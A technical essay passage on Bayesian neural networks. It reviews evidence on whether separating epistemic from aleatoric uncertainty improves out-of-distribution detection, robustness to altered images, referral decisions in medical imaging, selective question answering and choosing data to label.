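In the first HMC study, lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy MNIST digits. But when Izmailov and colleagues tried $T = 0.01$ on a wider range of corruptions, it helped mainly with noise. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under brightness changes and added stripes, and the average over all corruptions hardly improved.

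Correcting only the assumed noise should not help with dead pixels. Counting each label more often changes the likelihood, which does not depend on the unused weights. Kapoor and colleagues' model and DirClip reward confident predictions on the training images, and those weights do not affect these predictions either. A BNN could therefore describe the noise in Hospital A's labels perfectly and still misread an X-ray because of a bright marker in the corner.

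## How well do Bayesian networks flag unfamiliar inputs?

A BNN that predicts badly under shift can still be useful if its uncertainty shows which inputs are unfamiliar. The HMC study's detection test used only the confidence of the averaged prediction, so it could not show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. A test of that would need to use epistemic uncertainty alone, preferably on data that include familiar but ambiguous inputs, because confidence can be low for both those and unfamiliar inputs.

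### Choosing a score

A detector computes a score for each new input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so researchers often set the threshold using familiar data, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs are not flagged. Four scores are common: maximum probability (the probability of the predicted label), total entropy, mutual information, and distance in feature space (how far the input's internal representation is from those of the training inputs). Only mutual information requires more than one weight setting.

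In theory, mutual information should not confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones, for the same reason it separated the two kinds of 50% prediction earlier. Suppose two posterior draws each give an ambiguous digit a 50% probability of being a 4 and 50% of being a 9. For a picture of a coat, one draw gives 90% to 4 and 10% to 9, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the draws gives both images the same maximum probability and total entropy, but the mutual information is zero for the digit and 0.368 nats for the coat.

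A single network can even rank the two images in the wrong order. Either draw alone has an entropy of 0.693 nats for the digit but only 0.325 for the coat, so the coat looks more familiar. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that this problem is general. If an ensemble gives two inputs the same total entropy, at least one member has a lower entropy for the input with the higher mutual information. This follows because the members' average entropy equals the total minus the mutual information.

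On standard benchmarks, however, mutual information has little advantage. The table gives AUROCs from the same paper for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (first two columns) and ImageNet (last column). The ensembles had five members for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. ImageNet-O consists of images from classes outside ImageNet, which its makers selected because an ordinary network was confident about them.

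| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.507 |
| Total entropy, ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.555 |
| Feature density, one network | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.594 |

On CIFAR-10, mutual information did slightly worse than total entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that curated datasets contain few ambiguous images. If aleatoric uncertainty is low everywhere, total entropy already measures epistemic uncertainty well, so subtracting the aleatoric part gains nothing. On ImageNet-O, mutual information did better than total entropy, but its score of 0.555 is barely better than guessing, and the way the images were selected puts any confidence-based score at a disadvantage. In Mucsányi and colleagues' test on corrupted photographs, the aleatoric estimates did better than the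 epistemic ones.

### Clear digits, ambiguous digits and clothes

Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST to test how well networks detect unfamiliar inputs when ambiguous inputs are common. It adds digits with more than one plausible label to the clear digits of MNIST, and networks train on both kinds. The unfamiliar images are the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, so a good detector should flag a coat but not a digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

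Their own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, uses a single point-estimate network with two separate scores. The entropy of the prediction measures ambiguity, and a density in feature space measures familiarity. After ordinary training, one takes the network's internal representation $z$ of every training image and fits a Gaussian to each class. The density of a new image is the sum of these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is:

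$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y)$$

A low density means that the image is unlike every class, in which case one should trust neither the predicted label nor its entropy.

This works only if the network's representations of unfamiliar images differ from those of familiar ones. A network that learns only what it needs to tell digits apart may give a coat nearly the same representation as a 4, a problem called feature collapse. To prevent this, Mukhoti and colleagues use a residual network, in which a layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$ instead of replacing it. They also apply spectral normalisation, which limits how much the corrections for two inputs can differ, relative to the distance between the inputs. If that limit is 0.5, two inputs that are 1 apart will be between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after the layer. Layers that shrink the representation can still merge different inputs,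 so this does not guarantee that the whole network keeps them apart.

The table gives the AUROC for telling clothes from both kinds of digit.

| Network | Entropy of the prediction | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, and its errors came from images of clothes with entropy similar to that of ambiguous digits. Feature density was almost perfect in the residual network but worse than entropy in LeNet. The residual connections may matter more than spectral normalisation. In a larger residual network trained on CIFAR-10, density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961 without the normalisation and 0.979 with it.

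A point-estimate network can therefore separate ambiguous from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, at least when they are as different as coats are from digits. Ensembles also benefited from separating the two. Mukhoti and colleagues chose new images to label from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one, and they got more accurate networks when they chose by an ensemble's mutual information than when they chose by its total entropy.

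*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies how coarsely the parameters of a BNN's weight distributions can be stored. Its BNN, trained on Dirty-MNIST, was small, with two layers of 100 units and a mean-field Gaussian posterior. It detected images of clothes with an AUROC of 0.847, apparently using mutual information as the score. The ordinary networks in the table did at least as well using entropy, but they were much larger, so the comparison is uneven. The BNN was much better at separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.970.

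The 0.847 figure may also be unreliable. Rounding the means and widths of the weight distributions to 3 bits raised it to 0.931, but rounding the sampled weights as well lowered it to 0.747. In a version with ReLU units and weights rounded to 7 bits, the uncertainty estimates for clothes and ambiguous digits overlapped heavily, but they stayed separate with a smoother unit.

For numerical predictions, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) report better separation in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*. They trained BNNs to estimate the brightness of a spot in small artificial images. As they added background noise, the aleatoric estimate rose while the epistemic one stayed roughly constant, which is what the third premise requires. The epistemic estimate detected altered images about as well as a network trained specifically to tell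 real images from generated ones. But it was also high for spots of medium brightness, which were in the training data. Such spots can appear in many positions, so each image looks unlike the others. A high epistemic estimate can therefore mean that an image is rare, not necessarily that it comes from a different source.

### Training on few images

Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when there is little training data. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* by training an ordinary network and a mean-field BNN of the same design on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images came from four datasets: clothes, Japanese characters, letters in unusual fonts, and handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot). The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the four datasets.

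| Training digits | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, nearest neighbours | BNN, total entropy | BNN, mutual information | BNN, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.938 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.964 |

The nearest-neighbour score compares an image's logits with those of similar training images and adjusts for how close the image is to each class. The Bayesian version first averages the logits over 500 draws of the network's weights.

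The BNN's mutual information had a higher AUROC than the ordinary network's entropy, by 0.40 with 500 training digits, 0.17 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 5,000. Much of the first drop comes from Omniglot, where the ordinary network trained on 500 digits had an AUROC of only 0.145, meaning it usually ranked the unfamiliar characters as more familiar than digits. Without Omniglot, the lead shrinks more steadily, from 0.27 to 0.20 to 0.12. The Bayesian advantage therefore shrinks with more data, but it was still substantial at 5,000 digits.

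It is less clear whether epistemic uncertainty caused this advantage. The BNN's total entropy detected unfamiliar images about as well as its mutual information, so the gain may come from averaging over weight settings rather than from separating the two uncertainties. The BNN also classified digits more accurately, at 92.6% compared with 84.2% after training on 500 digits. By 5,000 digits the accuracies were similar (97.9% and 97.0%), so accuracy does not explain the whole gap. But Raina and Schmah tuned the BNN's prior, while they trained the ordinary network by maximum likelihood, which has no prior and so does not penalise extreme weights. Scoring images by nearest neighbours instead of entropy also helped the ordinary network a great deal, bringing it within 0.034 of the BNN's mutual information at every training-set size.

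On 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, mutual information did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.912 for the same BNN's total entropy and 0.905 for an ordinary network's entropy. For photographs of textures, mutual information reached only 0.564, compared with 0.969 for total entropy.

Raina and Schmah blame the prior, suggesting that priors with several peaks represent epistemic uncertainty better. Their MNIST network used a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior for each weight, while their CIFAR-10 network used a single Gaussian based on weights already trained on ImageNet. But both Gaussians in the mixture are centred on zero, so it also has only one peak. The two experiments also used different networks, and only the CIFAR-10 network started from pretrained weights. Pretraining is a plausible alternative explanation, since de Jong and colleagues found very small epistemic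 estimates in networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights.

### How closely uncertainty follows distance

Most detection tests only classify inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether epistemic uncertainty also grows with the size of the shift. They studied encoders, networks that turn a stretch of a time series into a list of numbers used for forecasting. To measure an encoder's epistemic uncertainty, they ran the same data through it with 50 draws from the posterior over its weights and calculated how much the resulting numbers varied. They then divided this by the encoder's average uncertainty on its training data, so a ratio above 1 means higher uncertainty than the training average.

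They measured the distance between two datasets with eight summary statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. The table covers three encoders and eight kinds of data. Each cell gives the distance from the encoder's training data, followed by the uncertainty ratio.

| Data | Torque encoder | Sound encoder | Temperature encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
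| Torque | 0, 1.00 | 1.06, 0.75 | 1.74, 1.54 |
| Sound recordings | 1.06, 3.18 | 0, 1.00 | 1.94, 2.00 |
| Human motion | 1.06, 0.96 | 1.87, 0.78 | 1.86, 1.44 |
| Transformer temperature | 1.74, 7.76 | 1.94, 1.98 | 0, 1.00 |
| Weather | 1.13, 3.91 | 1.06, 1.29 | 1.55, 1.63 |
| Torque, second condition | 4.04, 18.6 | 3.70, 2.98 | 5.40, 5.75 |
| Torque, third condition | 30.8, 144 | 30.5, 3.04 | 32.2, 34.6 |
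| Electricity consumption | 420, 1,878 | 420, 2.76 | 418, 408 |

The rank correlation between distance and uncertainty was 0.929 for the torque encoder, 0.810 for the sound encoder and 0.905 for the temperature encoder. These values depend partly on the three most distant datasets. Among the five nearest, which include each encoder's own training data, the correlations fall to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6.

Uncertainty did not always rise with distance from the training data. The torque encoder's uncertainty was slightly lower for human motion than for its own training data, but more than three times as high for sound recordings at nearly the same distance. The sound encoder's uncertainty was lower for both torque and human motion than for its own training data. It also levelled off, and was lower for electricity consumption than for torque data, which was less than a hundredth as far away. For the temperature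 encoder, ranking weather, torque and human motion by uncertainty gave the reverse of their order by distance. An alarm that goes off when uncertainty exceeds its level on the training data would have missed human motion with two of the three encoders.

Toure and colleagues show that a ratio below 1 does not require anything unusual. They construct a small linear encoder in which the weights for one input have a variance of 12 and those for another have a variance of 3. If the training data use only the first input and the new data use only the second, the ratio is $\sqrt{3}/\sqrt{12} = 0.5$, even though the two datasets have nothing in common. This family of approximate posteriors allows such a result, but a good posterior should be more certain about the weights that the training data used.

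The very high ratios may be partly due to large input values. The distance measure doesn't rescale the data, so data with large values count as distant. Large inputs also magnify any uncertainty about the weights that multiply them, as in the linear regression where epistemic uncertainty grew with $x^2$. Part of the correlation may therefore arise only because distance and epistemic uncertainty both increase with the amplitude of the signal.

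### Is uncertainty about the label the right thing to measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is misconceived. That uncertainty is about which of the classifier's labels is correct, and it need not indicate whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

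Their example is a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. Given a picture of a dog, it may confidently answer "truck" because the features that distinguish trucks from cars match some features of the dog. Dogs are easy to tell from both, but the training didn't reward the network for learning to do so.

They found that networks trained on ImageNet can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the networks' uncertainty is justified. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs, so detecting the textures was close to guessing. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than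 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 10 in 10,000 X-rays were unfamiliar, a detector with these error rates would raise about 500 false alarms and catch at most four of the ten.

Distances in feature space had similar problems. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of familiar and unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features, but the limit applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

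Mutual information avoids part of this objection. When a photograph shows two objects, all plausible weight settings can agree that both labels are likely, so the mutual information stays low. But it also stays low if every plausible setting answers "truck" for the dog, so it doesn't flag the dog as unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues give a separate argument that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure unfamiliarity. As the training set grows, the posterior narrows, and with unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty would disappear, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrate this with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a network that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of the MAP solution.

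This argument is too general. In Young's coin example, collecting more familiar examples never reduces epistemic uncertainty at the unfamiliar input. Such uncertainty disappears only if the training data eventually determine the prediction for unfamiliar inputs too. They do for a linear last layer if the training images vary in every direction of its feature space, but they may not for a whole network.

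Detection also does not have to get worse when epistemic uncertainty shrinks, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked. In the earlier linear regression, the epistemic part is 100 times larger at $x = 10$ than at $x = 1$ for any number of training examples. A score that uses only the epistemic part would therefore rank these inputs equally well after a thousandfold increase in data. Total uncertainty would differ much less between them, since the noise stays the same while the epistemic part shrinks. Li and colleagues' illustration uses the maximum probability, which has the same weakness.

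The other experiments also give some reason to doubt that more data makes detection worse. In Raina and Schmah's tests, the AUROC of mutual information rose from 0.867 to 0.953 as the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 digits. Mukhoti and colleagues found that an ensemble's average mutual information on familiar photographs fell from 0.457 to 0.048 nats as the training set grew from a tenth of CIFAR-10 to all of it. Yet their ensemble of larger networks, trained on the full dataset, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.972. However, house numbers are easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles, and the results on ImageNet-O fit Li and colleagues' pessimism much better.

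Measuring familiarity directly is not a complete solution either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is unfamiliar are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and the training data provide information only about the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector that knows the familiar distribution exactly and flags improbable inputs has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that simply flags large values of $x$ has an AUROC of 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, flagging large values would give 0.08, while the detector based on the familiar distribution would still have 0.86. The best detector therefore depends on what kind of unfamiliar input one expects.

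Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training set has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to sort inputs into keyboards, porcupines and everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the third class. The network put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

They also warn that better detection can make predictions worse. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a separate set of unfamiliar images helped it detect most kinds of new class, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the original classes. D'Angelo and Henning describe the same conflict in choosing a prior.

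### Deliberately altered inputs

Images altered to make a network misclassify them are an extreme test of detection. The changes can be so small that a person would hardly notice them. Such images are unlikely to occur naturally, so one might expect a BNN to be uncertain about them if epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs.

Early results were encouraging. Smith and Gal (2018) reported that epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout could help detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. Carbone and colleagues (2020) reported that BNNs trained with either HMC or variational inference stayed accurate on altered images. They expected this in theory because, with unlimited training data, the small changes that would harm the predictions of individual weight settings tend to cancel out in the average.

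Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined these claims in *Attacking Bayes*. They found errors in the code behind the earlier results, and the evidence of robustness disappeared when they corrected those errors. They accept Carbone and colleagues' theory, but it describes a limit that real training sets do not reach.

They then ran their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with HMC, mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and a newer method that approximates the posterior over functions instead of weights. Fairly simple alterations to the images caused errors with all four methods. The networks' uncertainty also failed to flag the altered images, even though the alterations were meant only to cause errors, not to escape detection. Since HMC failed too, better approximations of the posterior are unlikely to solve the problem.

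Feng and colleagues also showed that BNNs that normally distinguished digits from clothes, or CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, mostly rejected familiar images after slight alterations. In a hospital, this would send ordinary X-rays to the radiologist and let unfamiliar ones through. According to them, the only defence that has held up against alterations of the usual size is training on altered images, which does not require a posterior.

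## Does knowing which kind of uncertainty is present lead to better decisions?

The fourth premise of the argument for BNNs is that acting on their uncertainty estimates reduces harm. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should help when each calls for a different response. As de Jong and colleagues point out, a person may recognise an object that was missing from the network's training data, so the image should be passed to a person. If something blocks the view of the object, a person can't identify it either, and taking a new picture is the better response. Similarly, a hospital should pay for new labels where its network's epistemic uncertainty is high, not where the labels are noisy. A language model should request clarification if a question is ambiguous, but decline to answer if it lacks the relevant information.

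### Refer the patient or retake the X-ray?

Suppose the averaged prediction for each of two X-rays is a 50% chance of pneumonia. The first X-ray comes from an unfamiliar scanner, and half the plausible weight settings predict 90% while the other half predict 10%. The second is blurred, and every setting predicts 50%. The losses are 100 for a wrong diagnosis, 15 for a radiologist's opinion and 20 for a new X-ray.

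The radiologist misreads 10% of images from the unfamiliar scanner but can only guess at blurred ones. Retaking a blurred X-ray reduces the network's error rate to 5%, but a second image from the unfamiliar scanner leaves the network as unsure as before. The expected costs are:

| Action | Unfamiliar scanner | Blurred image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the network's answer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
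| Refer to the radiologist | 25 | 65 | 45 |
| Retake the X-ray | 70 | 25 | 47.5 |

Total uncertainty is the same for both images, so a hospital that relies on it has to treat them alike. If the two kinds of image are equally common, its best option is to refer every patient, at an average cost of 45. A hospital that can tell them apart can refer patients with the first kind and retake images of the second kind, which lowers the average cost to 25.

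The hospital can benefit even if its estimates aren't very accurate. If it mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty in a share $e$ of cases, the average cost is $25 + 42.5e$, which is below 45 as long as $e$ is below 47%. But de Jong and colleagues warn that when an object is not visible, the epistemic estimate tends to rise with the aleatoric one, which makes such mix-ups more likely. A simple measure of sharpness might also find the blurred images without a posterior.

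With some other costs, separating the two kinds of uncertainty would not change the decision. If a wrong diagnosis cost only 20, accepting the network's answer would cost 10 on average, less than either alternative. If instead the only alternative were a laboratory test that settled the diagnosis at a cost of 30, the hospital should order it for both patients.

### When total uncertainty is enough

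Write $A$ for the expected cost of errors that would remain if we knew the right weights, and $E$ for the extra cost of not knowing them. Accepting the network's answer costs $A + E$. Suppose an expert charges a fee $c$, knows everything the network could have learned, and still suffers a share $k$ of the cost of noise. We should refer the case if $A + E$ is greater than $c + kA$, which means

$$(1-k)A + E > c$$

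If the noise does not affect the expert, as with the laboratory test, $k$ is 0 and only total uncertainty matters. If the noise affects the expert as much as the network, $k$ is 1 and only epistemic uncertainty matters. In the X-ray example, $E$ is 40 for the unfamiliar scanner and 0 for the blurred image, so paying the radiologist's fee of 15 is worthwhile only for the unfamiliar scanner.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, prove the corresponding results for a network that can abstain for a fixed penalty. If its predictions are scored by their full loss, it should abstain when total uncertainty exceeds the penalty. If they are scored by regret, meaning their excess loss over the best possible prediction, it should abstain when epistemic uncertainty exceeds the penalty.

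Most tests of abstention count all errors, so total uncertainty should do best. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, checked this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicted the type of forest growing at a location. They let the same model abstain on a growing share of cases and averaged its error rate on the rest.

| How uncertainty is measured | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
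|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| Expected error rate | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |

Total uncertainty did best whether it was measured by entropy or by expected error rate. Switching from entropy to expected error rate also helped more than choosing the best component. A prediction that gives two labels 50% each has lower entropy than one that gives one label 60% and eight others 5% each, but the first is more likely to be wrong.

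A hospital might want to limit both its errors and its regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule for accepting cases then compares a weighted sum of $A$ and $E$ with a threshold. The weight on $E$ is at least as large as the weight on $A$, as in the formula for the expert. In principle, good separate estimates of $A$ and $E$ would therefore let one network serve hospitals with different priorities.

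To test this, they used images that several people had labelled, with the spread of labels as a proxy for the true aleatoric uncertainty. On most of their datasets, total and epistemic uncertainty ranked the images so similarly that a single score was almost optimal for every purpose. The rankings clearly differed on two datasets, one of pigs and one of trees. On those, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate. The comparison favoured the weighted sum, because the researchers chose its weights using the test data. In theory, then, separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful, but current estimates are too poor to realise that benefit.

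### Referring eye scans to a doctor

An earlier benchmark resembles the hospital example. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 retina scans from the United States to detect a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They tested the networks on 2,929 much noisier scans from India, taken with different equipment. Each network referred the scans with the highest total uncertainty to a doctor, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the rest.

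| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
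| Ensemble of three mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

Referral helped every method on the American scans, but it hardly helped the point-estimate network on the Indian ones. That network would misdiagnose 138 of 1,000 Indian patients. Referring 500 patients at random would leave about 69 errors among the rest, and referring the 500 with the most uncertain predictions would leave 62. For the mean-field network, random referral would leave about 80 errors and uncertainty-based referral about 40.

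This is good evidence that some approximate Bayesian methods can make referral more useful under shift. But a hospital could not have chosen the right one from the American results. Monte Carlo dropout was the best single network on the American scans but little better than the point-estimate network in India. Mean-field inference did worse than the point-estimate network on American scans but much better on Indian ones. A variant of mean-field inference that samples weights differently was 71.8% accurate in India before referral, and 81.5% after half the scans had gone to a doctor.

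Band and colleagues are more pessimistic about the Indian results, because for most methods the AUROC for detecting the disease fell as more scans went to a doctor. The deep ensemble's AUROC fell from 94.2% to 91.2% when it referred half the scans, even though its accuracy rose. Referral removes the borderline cases, so the few remaining errors are confident ones, which lower the AUROC a great deal. Accuracy measures more directly how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

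A second test used networks trained only on scans with at most moderate disease and evaluated them on 3,524 severe cases. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of these cases, while the point-estimate network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same accuracy. Mean-field inference, which had done well on the Indian scans, missed many severe cases while giving high-confidence predictions for them. No Bayesian method was reliably better under both shifts.

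The benchmark does not test whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty improves decisions. Band and colleagues ranked scans by total uncertainty because both kinds can cause errors. They also did not measure how well doctors would read the referred scans. If the prediction for an Indian scan was uncertain because the image was noisy, a new scan might have been more useful than a second opinion.

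Other evidence on abstention under shift is mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues could still use uncertainty to identify errors on corrupted ImageNet photographs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that abstention falls further short of its ideal as the shift grows, based on tests with corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and cancer detection at a new hospital system.

### Answering only when an error is very unlikely

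In some applications, even one wrong answer in a hundred is too many. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about photographs, such as whether a pedestrian light shows "walk". The researchers fine-tuned the models with iVON, the form of mean-field variational inference that Seligmann and colleagues had found hard to tune, and averaged predictions over 64 weight samples.

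They measured the share of questions that a model could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. The table shows the results for the largest model, BEiT-3 large. The second row uses only the average weights that iVON found, so it doesn't average predictions.

| Method | Accuracy on all questions | Answered at 0.5% error | Answered at 1% error | Answered at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
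| Ordinary training | 78.6% | 21.6% | 32.2% | 63.2% |
| iVON, average weights only | 79.0% | 25.3% | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.4% | 25.3% | 34.5% | 63.0% |
| Ensemble of three ordinary models | 79.5% | 26.5% | 37.0% | 66.3% |
| iVON, 64 samples | 78.9% | 28.1% | 37.1% | 64.7% |

The full method answered 6.5 percentage points more of the questions than ordinary training did at the strictest limit, but only 1.5 points more at a 5% limit. Its accuracy was almost the same, so the gain at the strictest limit came from better confidence scores.

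Part of that gain came from using the variance of the predictions. For a single model, people usually rank answers by their probability, or by their average probability if there are several weight samples. Wieczorek and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation:

$$\text{score} = \bar\mu - \bar\sigma$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average probability of the chosen answer and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the weight samples. If two answers both have an average probability of 0.95, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for one and 0.10 for the other, their scores are 0.94 and 0.85. The second answer is therefore the first to be withheld.

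This is close to a direct test of separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because both scores use the same model and answers, and only one accounts for disagreement separately. With BEiT-3 large, subtracting the standard deviation raised the share of questions answered at a 0.5% error limit from 27.1% to 28.1%. On a second task, judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, the share rose from 27.6% to 32.9%. At a 5% limit, subtracting it made almost no difference on either task.

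Training with iVON therefore accounts for 3.7 points of the 6.5-point gain on the first task, and this part, more than half of the total, did not require multiple predictions. Averaging accounts for 1.8 points and the standard deviation for 1.0.

If the posterior were right, the average probability would already account for disagreement among the samples. The gain from using the standard deviation therefore suggests that the average is too high when the samples disagree, which supports using epistemic uncertainty as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. But the same score gave no consistent benefit with Monte Carlo dropout, so the usefulness of the warning depends on how one approximates the posterior.

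To simulate a shift, Wieczorek and colleagues replaced a growing share of the questions with harder ones that people had written to fool such models. Accuracy fell equally fast with iVON and ordinary training, but iVON remained better calibrated. The share of questions answered at a 1% error limit also fell by the same number of points for both. The researchers interpret this as a sign that iVON is more robust, because an equal gap is a larger relative advantage when both shares are small. A more cautious reading is that iVON kept the lead it already had on familiar questions. The researchers compared the two scores only on familiar data, so we don't know whether the standard deviation helps more under shift.

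iVON has improved results on audio as well as photographs. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), it raised the share of questions answered at a 5% error limit from 41.8% to 58.4%. That comparison tests Bayesian training and averaging, not the separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Rescaling the two kinds separately

*JUCAL* rescales an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, using one constant for each. This can improve decisions because it changes which cases rank as most uncertain. The common alternative, applying a single temperature to the averaged prediction, did not change that ranking in the paper's experiments.

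The experiments used ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. On most of these datasets, the separate rescaling lowered the average error rate across all levels of abstention. It also shortened the average list of possible labels by up to 20%. Suppose a hospital wants a list that contains the correct diagnosis 99% of the time, and a doctor has to step in whenever the list has more than one entry. If no list has more than two entries, shortening the average list from 1.2 entries to 1.1 cuts the share of patients who need a doctor from 20% to 10%.

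Some of this improvement may not require two constants. Applying a single temperature to each network before averaging, instead of to the average, also shortened the lists. It changes the ranking too, because it affects confident networks differently from less confident ones. The fairest test therefore compares the split with this version rather than with a temperature applied to the average.

The main experiments used random splits of each dataset, so the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. In artificial examples with one or two input dimensions, the method makes an ensemble less confident far from the training data, but these examples do not test it under a real shift.

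Hardly any published experiment compares a decision rule that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with one that uses total uncertainty, on the same model and under a realistic shift. Such an experiment would need shifted data that include both unreadable and unfamiliar inputs. Both rules would have to use the same predictions and be allowed to refer the same number of cases to experts. Researchers would also have to record how well the experts did on those cases, since a referral is only useful if the expert does better than the network.

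### Choosing which data to label

The case for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is stronger when choosing which data to label. In experiments by Depeweg and colleagues and by Mukhoti and colleagues, choosing by epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing by total uncertainty when many of the candidates were noisy or ambiguous.

High epistemic uncertainty about an image does not guarantee that labelling it will be useful. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with the network's true regret on each image, which they could calculate because several people had labelled every candidate. On image datasets from fields such as microscopy, labelling the images with the highest regret was typically 4% worse than labelling images at random, for networks trained on one label per image. For estimating people's ages from photographs, it was 7.5% better than random. In both cases, simpler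 scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally did better than the true regret.

This happens because regret is measured on a single image, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves the network across all images. Suppose a network's error rate is 40 percentage points higher than necessary on a kind of X-ray that makes up one in 10,000 images, and 2 points higher on a kind that makes up one in ten. Fixing the rare problem would lower the overall error rate by 0.004 points, while fixing the common one would lower it by 0.2 points.

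The choice of epistemic measure also matters. Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic measures on images of digits, tissue and blood cells. The most efficient was positive only if plausible weight settings disagreed about which label was most likely. For example, if two settings give pneumonia probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95, mutual information is positive, but this measure is zero because both settings predict pneumonia. Because all three measures were epistemic, the comparison does not show that epistemic uncertainty works better than total uncertainty.

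In both of these studies, the candidates came from the same source as the test data. Under a shift, labels from the old source may be useless however well the hospital chooses them, as Young's coin example showed.

### Asking for clarification or declining to answer

The right response from a language model also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Asked for the capital of Georgia, a model might answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half. The question is ambiguous, so the model should ask whether the user means the country or the US state. A model might also be evenly split between two years for the construction of a particular village's church. A clarifying question won't help there, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

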